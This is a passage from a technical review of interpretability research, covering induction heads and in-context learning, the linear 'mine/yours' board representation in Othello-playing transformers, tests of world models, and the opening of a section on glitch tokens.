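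Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran the opposite experiment, which is more informative about the original claim. They removed much of the incentive to copy. If "Mayor Okafor" had already occurred in a text, their training ignored the model's prediction of "Okafor" after the next "Mayor". This rule affected 31.7 per cent of the tokens. Such a rule is drastic because repetition is so common. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, estimate that about 60 per cent of the tokens in one popular training dataset have already appeared in the preceding context.

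The billion-parameter model that ignored repeated pairs in training had fewer and weaker induction heads than an ordinary model, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower. A control model ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated sequences correctly 93.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the ordinary model, compared with 13.3 per cent for the model that ignored repeated pairs. The missing training signal alone therefore did not cause the drop in accuracy.

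The model with weak copying could still learn from a few examples. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as translating a word, it scored 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model scored 20.6 per cent. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues left out examples with the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1 per cent and the model with weak copying rose to 22.1 per cent. Part of the ordinary model's apparent few-shot ability had therefore been copying. Function-vector heads still formed in the model with weak copying and mattered for its answers.

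The same experiment supports Olsson and colleagues when in-context learning is measured as they measured it, by token-loss difference. The ordinary model's score jumped early in training as usual, but the other model's got worse. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models scored about the same. The jump therefore seems to come mainly from the model learning to copy.

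Copying still helps with some few-shot tasks, but it doesn't have to come from induction heads. Godey and Artzi gave models a separate output component that can point to an earlier token and copy it. These models relied on fewer induction heads, yet at 1.7 billion parameters their few-shot score on a test with long prompts rose from 20.7 to 28.3.

### Which version of the claim survives

Olsson and colleagues can fairly reply that they never made the claim that Yin and Steinhardt refuted. They presented a hypothesis, rated the evidence for large models as correlational, and measured something other than few-shot accuracy. Their behavioural definition also counts function-vector heads that perform induction as induction heads, and exclusion protects exactly those heads from ablation. But most of the top function-vector heads are not top induction heads, which limits this reply.

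Another defence of induction heads is that they may develop into function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve around the time induction heads appeared.

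Yin and Steinhardt offered this as a conjecture, and it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. An alternative is that some heads always combine both roles and that their attention spreads out as they take on more functions. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harmed in-context learning considerably, which is hard to reconcile with that alternative.

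Şahin and colleagues' experiment weakens the idea that induction heads are a necessary stage in developing in-context learning. When the examples did not include the right answer, few-shot ability emerged at about the same time whether or not the model had learned to copy well. However, weak induction heads remained and might have been enough to start in-context learning. A stricter version of the training rule, which also ignored repetitions of similar tokens, cut copying by 89 per cent. Under normal conditions, that model did worse than the ordinary one on most tasks. When the right answer was missing from the examples, it did better on 62 per cent of the tasks that showed a clear difference. The main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, though a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

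The modest claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning has held up, including in models with up to 20 billion parameters, and they matter most when the answer is somewhere in the prompt. The larger claim, that they account for most in-context learning, depends on using the original measure, the token-loss difference. Copying accounts for most of the sudden early rise in that measure, at least in the 1-billion-parameter model where Şahin and colleagues tested this, but nobody has shown that induction heads account for most of the benefit of context in a finished large model. Many later readers took the claim as an explanation of few-shot learning in models with more than a billion parameters, and that version has been overturned.

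## The linear board state in Othello-playing models

The Othello finding describes the form in which a network stores a result, in this case the board position, whereas the circular algorithm and induction heads describe how a network computes something.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move passes. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can flip many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on a square.

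In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on move lists from 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network's only task was to predict the next move, and its input included neither the rules nor the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of positions, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had not been trained on was 0.02 per cent.

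### The evidence for a nonlinear board

Li and colleagues then trained linear and nonlinear probes to read each square as black, white or empty. The nonlinear probe has two matrices instead of one, with a layer of ReLUs between them. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe performed poorly on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe was not computing the board state by itself. The linear probe was only about six percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one.

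For their gradient-descent edits, Li and colleagues chose a square and a new state for it, and changed the activations at the last position:

x′ = x − α · (gradient of the probe's loss)

Here x is the activation vector, α is the step size, and the loss measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth on, because later layers would otherwise restore information from the unedited ones.

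The score compares the new board's N legal moves with the network's N highest-rated moves and adds up the false positives and false negatives. Each wrong move counts twice because it also displaces a right one. Over 1,000 cases, the edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about one wrong move in 17 cases. In another 1,000 cases, the edits produced boards that legal play can never reach, so the network can't have memorized its answers to them. The average in these cases fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

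These edits are strong evidence that the network uses something the probe found. Li and colleagues also concluded from the difference between the two kinds of probe that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The second conclusion was a problem for much of interpretability research, which assumes that networks represent features as directions in their activations. Nanda reports a discussion in which two specialists disagreed about the question. Chris Olah predicted that the representation was linear and that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of it. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the paper, expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

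Nanda found the answer by looking at individual neurons, some of which were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This makes sense if the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The network predicts moves for both players, and swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's, so this coding lets it use one set of rules for both.

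The first two moves of a game show why the coding matters. D4 and E5 start with black discs, and D5 and E4 with white ones. Black plays F4 and flips E4 to black. White then plays F3 and flips E4 back to white.

| Square | After move 1, White to play | After move 2, Black to play |
|---|---|---|
| F4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D5 | white, mine | white, yours |
| E4 | black, yours | white, yours |

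The disc on F4 stays black but changes from "yours" to "mine", and the disc on D5 stays white but changes from "mine" to "yours". Over many games, each square goes through all four combinations of colour and owner.

A linear probe for colour cannot cope with this. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to play and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m·t = +1, but a linear probe can only compute

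score = a·m + b·t + c

The scores for the two black-disc cases, (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c. The scores for the two white-disc cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c. A linear probe that always scored black discs higher would need the first sum to be larger, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do so. As this account predicts, a linear probe trained only on odd or only on even moves was nearly perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other moves once Nanda reversed its output.

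In their follow-up paper on Othello, Nanda and colleagues compared the two ways of labelling squares in every layer. With the labels black, white and empty, the linear probe reached at most 75.0 per cent accuracy and the nonlinear probe reached 98.7 per cent. With mine, yours and empty, the linear probe reached 99.6 per cent. Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game would give 61.8 per cent.

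The follow-up paper presents its results as an addition to the 2022 study rather than a contradiction. The earlier measurements did hold up, since the linear probe for colour failed again and the network does use its internal board. But the follow-up overturned the conclusion that the board is nonlinear "in an essential way", because a linear probe could read the board after a simple change of labels.

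Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which feature one looks for. Wattenberg, a co-author of the follow-up, gave the example of a hypothetical network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly. One could therefore object that any representation is linear under a suitable description. In Othello, however, the choice of feature is not arbitrary, because the rules for a legal move refer only to one's own discs, the opponent's discs and empty squares.

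### Changing the board by adding a vector

If the network reads the board linearly, an edit shouldn't need a gradient search. Nanda's first edits reversed a disc's coordinate along the probe's direction after one layer. They worked in individual examples but needed some tuning, and Nanda called them the weakest part of the investigation. Nanda and colleagues later ran a systematic test, in which they added a vector in each layer:

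x′ = x + α · p

where p is the probe's direction for the wanted state of the square and α sets the strength. They scored 1,000 cases in the same way as Li and colleagues:

| Change to one square | No edit | Gradient edit with nonlinear probe | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The edit uses the same vector for a given square and state in every game, unlike a gradient search, which adapts to the position. It still works at least as well, which is the best evidence that later layers get the board state from these directions. The method also worked after move 30, where it cut the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

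Adding the vector in only a few layers was less effective. Nanda and colleagues suggest that information from unedited layers may persist in the residual stream, or that later layers may partly undo the change.

The network does not seem to keep a second linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained a linear probe that read squares with 99.4 per cent accuracy after layer 5, then removed the two directions that distinguish a square's three states and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33 per cent, no better than chance. This strengthens the linear claim, although linear probes can't rule out a further nonlinear copy.

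### Smaller networks, a smaller board and other architectures

The linear board state doesn't depend on one set of trained weights. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network instead of reusing the released one. The accuracy of their linear probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8 per cent after the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last three, almost exactly as in the original network. The accuracy of their linear probes for colour stayed at 75 to 76 per cent.

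Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with as few as one layer and one attention head, which still chose a legal move about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of a deeper one. To test whether the networks used this board information, they changed the activations so that the probe would read the board as it stood after a different move, then checked whether the predictions became more like those that normally follow that move.

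The edit had no such effect in the one-layer network, but in a network with four layers and one head it worked much as it did in the eight-layer network. A probe can therefore find a linear board state that the network doesn't use, so the evidence for the original network depends on the edits as well as the probes. Even in the eight-layer network, editing a single layer worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, where the probes were close to their highest accuracy, perhaps because the network had already used the board state by then.

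A blogger writing as alfredclwong repeated the probing experiment in 2025 as a first interpretability project. The replication used a six-by-six board and a network with 6 million parameters, compared with about 25 million in the original. After training on 2 million random games without passes, the network's top prediction was a legal move 99.97 per cent of the time. A linear probe that classified squares as theirs, mine or empty peaked at over 98 per cent accuracy, in layers 5 and 6.

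The probe classified the opponent's discs about five percentage points more accurately than those of the player about to move, probably because the disc just placed and the discs it flipped always belong to the opponent. The write-up does not repeat the edits, so it confirms that the board can be read in this form but not that the smaller network uses it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy when they matched the models' features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned similar features. This result mainly supports the broader claim that such models represent the board, and is weaker evidence about which coding makes that representation linear.

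In the newest check, *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) returned to the original network. The lists of moves do not mark passes. When one player passes, the other moves twice in a row, so counting moves doesn't always show whose turn it is. They replayed every game to work out the turns. With these turn labels, their linear probe read 99.4 per cent of the squares correctly after layer 5, on 1,000 games not used to train it.

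### What a probe could score from placement alone

An accuracy of 75 per cent sounds like partial success, but one can guess much of an Othello board without following the flips. A square stays empty until someone plays on it, and a disc often still has the colour it had when a player placed it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes comparing each probe with two reference points. The floor is the accuracy a classifier can reach from a chosen set of simple facts about the input, without access to the network. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the whole input. The distance between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes a share of it:

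share of headroom = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg, an independent researcher, used three sets of facts, each including the one before. The first contains the move number and the square's position. The second adds whether either player played on the square in the last four moves, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds who placed the disc on the square and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped.

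Garg tested the probes on the original network with 1,000 new random games. The linear probe for colour was about 74.5% accurate, and the one for "mine" and "yours" was about 98.6% accurate.

| Facts behind the floor | Floor, colour | Share of headroom, linear colour probe | Floor, mine/yours | Share of headroom, linear mine/yours probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
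| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Plus who placed the disc | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for colour did worse than a classifier given only who placed each disc. Part of the difference could come from the classifier, since Garg chose the best of several types and that one was nonlinear, but even a linear classifier given the same information reached 0.76. The negative share means that the linear colour score provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. It does not mean that the network encodes less than a record of placements, because the other coding shows that it encodes far more.

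By contrast, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92 per cent of what placement leaves unexplained. This supports the claim that the model represents the board linearly better than the raw accuracy of 99 per cent does, because much of that accuracy comes from squares that are easy to guess.

Garg's nonlinear probe for colour reached an accuracy of 0.892, which is 45 per cent of the way from the highest baseline to perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had reached about 0.98, which would be roughly 90 per cent of the way from the same baseline. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier studies, and so treats their results as lower bounds.

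The choice of floor is still a judgement, because a classifier that used rules of thumb to guess some of the flips would set a higher floor and leave the probes a smaller share.

### Networks trained on more than one set of rules

These networks each learned a single game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer networks on variants of Othello, some on a single variant and others on a pair. One variant flips only the outermost two trapped discs in a line. Another removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

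Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every variant, though less well in the networks trained on pairs, so the coding doesn't depend on the exact rule for flipping. In the paired networks, Chawla and colleagues also used directions learned from one game to edit the board in the other. These edits changed the predicted moves nearly as well as edits using directions learned from the same game.

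The cosine similarity between the directions for the normal game and those for the variant with fewer flips was about 0.95 in the early and late layers, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. For the variant that removes discs, it was about 0.67, and rotating one set of directions as a whole to fit the other raised it above 0.90 in most layers. Random directions reach about 0.68 after such a rotation, so the similarity above 0.90 is less impressive than it looks.

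The scrambled game gave the clearest result. The similarity between its directions and those of the normal game was 0.03 before rotation and 0.98 after. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation to the activations themselves and applied it while the network was processing a normal game. Applying it in any of the first seven layers made the network predict the corresponding moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly. The network's linear arrangements for the two sets of tokens differed only by a rotation.

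The network's directions for the two games are not identical, however. Many sequences of moves are legal both under the normal rules and with fewer flips, but lead to different boards. The more often the two games left a square in different states, the more its directions differed between them, and in the last layer the frequency of these mismatches explained 95 per cent of the variation. In such a network, "mine" on a given square no longer has exactly one direction, so the linear claim must specify which game the label refers to. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, always with equal shares of the two games, and did not test for nonlinear structure.

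### Structure shared between the directions

With 64 squares and three states, a standard probe has 192 directions, and it learns each square's three separately. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the directions consist of common parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, which all squares share. A linear map turns the network's activations h into a matrix B(h), and the score for a square s in state c is

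score(s, c) = r(s)ᵀ · B(h) · f(c)

For fixed r and f, the score is a linear function of the activations, so the new probe is a linear probe whose directions must each combine a square part and a state part. With 52 numbers in each square vector and two in each state vector, it reached 99 per cent accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the standard probe. The standard probe reached only 85 per cent when a general method compressed it to the same size, so the new probe's smaller size depends on this particular structure and not just on redundancy. Edits based on the new probe also left almost no errors in the predicted moves, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once.

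The square vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board, clearly more than when Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial encodings of Othello boards. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself multiplies square and state vectors. When each square vector has 64 numbers, the probe is equivalent to the standard one, so only probes with shorter square vectors are informative. The result doesn't undermine the linear claim, but it shows that the 192 directions are related to one another.

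Cao and colleagues also trained a probe of this type, which reached 99.2 per cent accuracy, and used it to test whether the probe's output tracks a single flip. They took 1,000 positions in which a move flips exactly one disc, and compared each move with another legal move by the same player that does not flip that disc. Before the move, the disc belongs to the opponent and so counts as "yours". If it flips, it belongs to the player who has just moved and is still "yours" for the next player, but if it does not flip, it becomes "mine".

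For that square, the probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "yours" differed by 13.98 logits between the two moves, which changes the odds by a factor of about a million. A record of who placed the disc would be the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

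## How the Othello model computes the board, and whether that is a world model

The probes and edits show that the Othello network represents the board and uses it, but not how it computes the board from a list of moves or the legal next moves from the board. It could do each step with a short general procedure, much like the rules of the game, or with many narrower rules that each cover a few squares.

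### A board built from local rules

Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined both steps in 2024, as part of a training programme run by Nanda. Their best guess was that the network had learned "just a bag of independent heuristics", meaning rules of thumb that are usually right but sometimes wrong.

One of their examples is neuron 421 in layer 1 (the eight layers are numbered 0 to 7). It seems to apply this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift the reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

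Suppose White has just played A4. If B4 and C4 held black discs and D4 a white one, the move traps the two black discs and flips them. B4, C4 and D4 are now all white, which is "yours" for Black, so the rule is right. But White's move may have been legal for another reason, such as trapping a black disc on B5 against a white disc on C6. If D4 is empty, B4 and C4 stay black, and the rule pushes all three squares the wrong way. Lin and colleagues saw the neuron misfire when B4 or C4 still belonged to the player about to move. In those cases the network took more layers to reach the correct state of the squares.

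Across many games, too, the probe's reading of a square often rose and fell from one layer to the next, as one would expect if the model were adding up many fallible rules that offset one another's errors.

### From the board to legal moves

The second step involves 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues treated each MLP neuron as a detector and checked which patterns it responded to. They scored the neurons by F1, which reaches 1 only if a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns.

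The team then switched off these neurons in positions that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 per cent and raised that of other squares by 0.03 per cent. The effect is in the predicted direction but small, so no single neuron determines whether a move is legal. In layer 7, switching off a neuron raised the probability of the matching move by 15 per cent on average. These neurons therefore normally lower the probability of their moves, perhaps because training on random games rewards a network for giving every legal move the same probability.

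Other neurons respond mainly to the move number. That is a useful hint, because corners and edges are rarely playable early in a game.

Lin and colleagues presented this as an interim report and said they could not rule out that the network also learned a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules. They proposed rebuilding the network by hand from its rules, which would be a much stronger test than finding many local rules. They also worried that the network is unusually large for such a simple game, with room for far more special cases than a language model could fit.

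### Finding the rules automatically

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which shares two authors with the 2024 report, used decision trees instead of a search by hand. A decision tree predicts a neuron's activity by applying yes-or-no tests, here at most four, to the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45 per cent. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-described neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons, especially in layers 5 and 6.

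The team ran a narrower test of whether the neurons do the particular job their trees describe. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, switched off the neurons that matched the first, and used the second as a control.

| Effect on the legal move | First pattern on the board | Control pattern on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
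| Cases falling below 10% of the original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Cases falling below 1% of the original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern, but how much more depends on the measure. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 5 to 10, which fits the stricter measures when the central squares are excluded. The average fall in probability, however, differs only by a factor of about two. In most cases the move also kept more than a tenth of its probability, and the researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

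### What attention contributes

One of those mechanisms probably involves attention. A transformer can't update a finished board after every move, as a person following the game would, because a layer can read only what earlier layers computed at previous positions. The board is mostly complete around layer 5, so only the last layers at the next move can read the finished version, and by then the new board should be finished too. The network therefore has to build each board from partly computed ones, and no single component can take the complete old board and work out which discs flip.

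Jim Maar's 2025 post on the same network describes how attention copies the colours of squares, including changes of ownership, from earlier moves to the current one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* acknowledges that these circuits are global and not rule-based, so its trees don't cover them. This is mild evidence against the view that each neuron holds one rule and the rules together make up the whole computation. It does not contradict the finding that later layers contain pattern detectors, since those work on a board state the network has already computed.

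### What "world model" adds

People use "world model" for anything from a readable board to a simulator that can plan ahead. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test. All three also worked on the original Othello study. Their basic condition is

φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

For Othello, w is the actual game, α turns it into a list of moves, f is the first part of the network, and g is a simple function such as a linear probe. The output of g has to match φ(w), a simplified description of the world, which here is the board; ordinary probing tests for this match. The world model is *causal* if changing the internal board also changes the network's output as predicted.

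Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input, and *emergent* only if none could read it from the output. The Othello network seems to meet both. Its input lists placements, and a linear function of placements cannot track which discs have been flipped. Its output gives legal moves, and different boards can have the same legal moves. So on this definition, calling the board representation a world model means that it is linearly decodable and causally used, that the network needed more than a linear function of its input to compute it, and that the network was not simply trained to output it.

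The definition is deliberately weak. It doesn't require a network to predict the effects of actions, and it allows a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write that the Othello network has a world model and also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics".

Yuan and Søgaard defend the "world model" label in another way. They took pairs of language models trained on Othello, fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer features to the other's, and found cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.97 between the aligned features. They call their results "considerably stronger evidence" than the earlier probes because the method does not depend on training a classifier on board labels.

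This evidence looks weaker than the probes. The similarities are between models, not between a model and the true board, so they could partly reflect something simpler that all the models track, such as the move number. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training chose an illegal move 24 to 38 per cent of the time. After training on the full set of random games, every model's error rate fell below 0.1 per cent, but the rate was still 2.8 to 6.2 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

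### Testing whether the same board leads to the same moves

Legal moves alone are poor evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping track of the board.

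They therefore proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should accept continuations that are legal only on the first board after the first sequence and reject them after the second. For the first test, they sampled up to 30 continuations of one sequence and counted the pair as a failure if the model gave any move in those continuations a probability below 1 per cent when it followed the other sequence.

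They ran the tests on two networks from the original study, one trained on random games and one on championship games:

| Test | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Different boards: share of the model's distinctions that are correct | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Different boards: share of true distinctions the model makes | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games when 10% of moves are replaced at random | 97% | 5% |

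The network trained on random games, the one behind the linear finding, passed nearly perfectly. Even when the experimenters replaced half its moves with the legal move it rated lowest, 97 per cent of its games stayed legal. The championship network failed almost completely, although its top moves were usually legal. It trained on about 130,000 games, compared with more than 20 million for the other network, and tournament players avoid many legal moves, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. Still, an architecture that learns a coherent board from one set of games may not learn one from another.

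### Testing how the network adapts

A year later, a partly overlapping team argued in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) that a model that has really learned the board should use it when trained on a new task. They trained their own Othello networks, then trained them further on 100 small datasets. Each dataset gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, so the label depended only on the board. They then checked whether a network extended the labels consistently, giving the same answer for move sequences that reach the same board and varying answers for different boards. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

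The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while an untrained one scored 0.71. It was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 to the untrained one's 0.84. It separated boards with different legal moves better (0.63) than different boards with the same legal moves (0.46), as did four other architectures. When the team trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves. The team concluded that the networks rely more on the set of legal next moves than on the true board.

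This conclusion calls for caution. A network that stores a board as 64 separate squares will treat similar boards alike, which counts against it when the labels are random. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other more, which could explain part of the gap. Knowledge of the board also carried over to less arbitrary tasks. After further training, the transformer could tell whether Black or White had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had never learned Othello.

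Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how both results can be true. In each position, they separated the squares that affect which moves are legal next from the squares that do not. Linear probes decoded the squares that affect legal moves more accurately in every layer, and the gap grew towards the output. The probes still decoded the other squares better than chance.

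In training, the error on the next move directly strengthens the network's representation of the squares that matter for that move. For the other squares, this direct effect was indistinguishable from zero, but training still affects them indirectly in two ways. Later positions can attend back to the current one, so training favours storing information that will help later. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit that learns to track a square when it matters will track it at other times too. One would therefore expect a bias towards legal moves from a network that represents the whole board, some of it less reliably.

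### Whether local rules exclude a world model

A network can use heuristics to compute a world model. In Othello, a set of local rules can produce a correct board, just as a person can add correctly from a memorised table of single-digit sums. Vafa and colleagues treat the two as alternatives when they cite the 2024 report on heuristics to support their view that the Othello network relies on heuristics rather than the board.

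The rules in the second step can be exact. A move is legal if and only if at least one of its 15 to 18 patterns is present, so a complete set of perfect pattern detectors would be the rule of the game, written out case by case. These detectors need the state of the squares as input, so finding them is evidence for an internal board. The first step uses fallible rules, such as the one for A4, but together they get more than 99 per cent of squares right. It isn't clear that a much tidier method was available to a network that can't update a finished board move by move.

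The network's errors give the sceptical reading some support, because rules of thumb that suit typical games should sometimes fail in unusual ones, where a short exact procedure would not. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. Garg found that its top move was legal in 99.94 per cent of positions overall but in 98.67 per cent after an unmarked pass. The second figure is also evidence against the sceptical reading, because the network must usually have worked out from the position that a player could not move. The errors are too rare to suggest that the network has no internal representation of the board, especially as it also coped with edited boards that cannot occur in play.

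The evidence supports the claim that the network trained on random games has a world model in the weak sense proposed by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the network can use its representation of the board equally well for any new task.

Some writers go further and treat the Othello result as evidence of understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives an account that fits the local rules, in which a system can understand something to a degree if its internal model tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, even if that competence is spread over many locally reliable fragments. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines the AI researcher Andrew Ng's bolder claim that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". It accepts that the edits show the model learned a board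 that plays a role in its predictions, but argues that calling this board a world model does not by itself justify a broader claim about understanding the world.

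## Glitch tokens and the under-training explanation

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suspected that glitch tokens appear rarely or never in a language model's training text. A language model has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some may be that rare, whereas almost every full game of Othello uses all 60 of the Othello network's tokens. The claim is easier to check than most in interpretability because it predicts which tokens will fail from how often they appear in the training text, which can be counted.

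### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most language models divide text into tokens by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is as large as the developers want. Suppose the sample is "cat cat cats cap". If one ignores the spaces, the first two merges are:

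| Step | Most frequent pair | New token | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | c·a·t, c·a·t, c·a·t·s, c·a·p |
| 1 | c + a (4 times) | ca | ca·t, ca·t, ca·t·s, ca·p |
| 2 | ca + t (3 times) | cat | cat, cat, cat·s, ca·p |

The tokenizer later applies the same merges to any new text. After the second merge, "ca" remains only in "cap", but it stays in the vocabulary because the tokenizer builds "cat" from it. A model given text that contains "cat" but not "cap" would never encounter the token "ca".

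A token can be rare in a model's training text because developers build the tokenizer separately, often on different text. If a username occurs thousands of times in the tokenizer's sample, it may get its own token. If the model's training text doesn't contain that username, the model never learns what to do with the token, although it still has an embedding and an unembedding row.

### The discovery

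Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident while developing a way to search for prompts that produce a chosen output. They had grouped the token embeddings of OpenAI's models into clusters, and the same odd strings kept appearing among the tokens nearest the clusters' centres. These included " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the first two begin with a space). When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

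To find more, they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. Automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy the remaining tokens in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the vocabulary.

Rumbelow and Watkins classed about 241 of these as "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT completed word fragments that seldom stand alone, repeating "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". The other 133 or so were "truly weird". ChatGPT stalled on them or substituted unrelated words, and the GPT-3 model sometimes responded with evasions or insults. The boundary between the two groups was unclear even then, and Rumbelow and Watkins offered their list of 141 candidates only as a starting point.

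Under the heading "A possible, partial explanation", they wrote that the tokens "may be those which had very little involvement in training". They reasoned that the vocabulary came from scraped web pages, while OpenAI had selected the models' training text more carefully. Their main evidence at this stage was what the strings looked like.

### Where the strings came from

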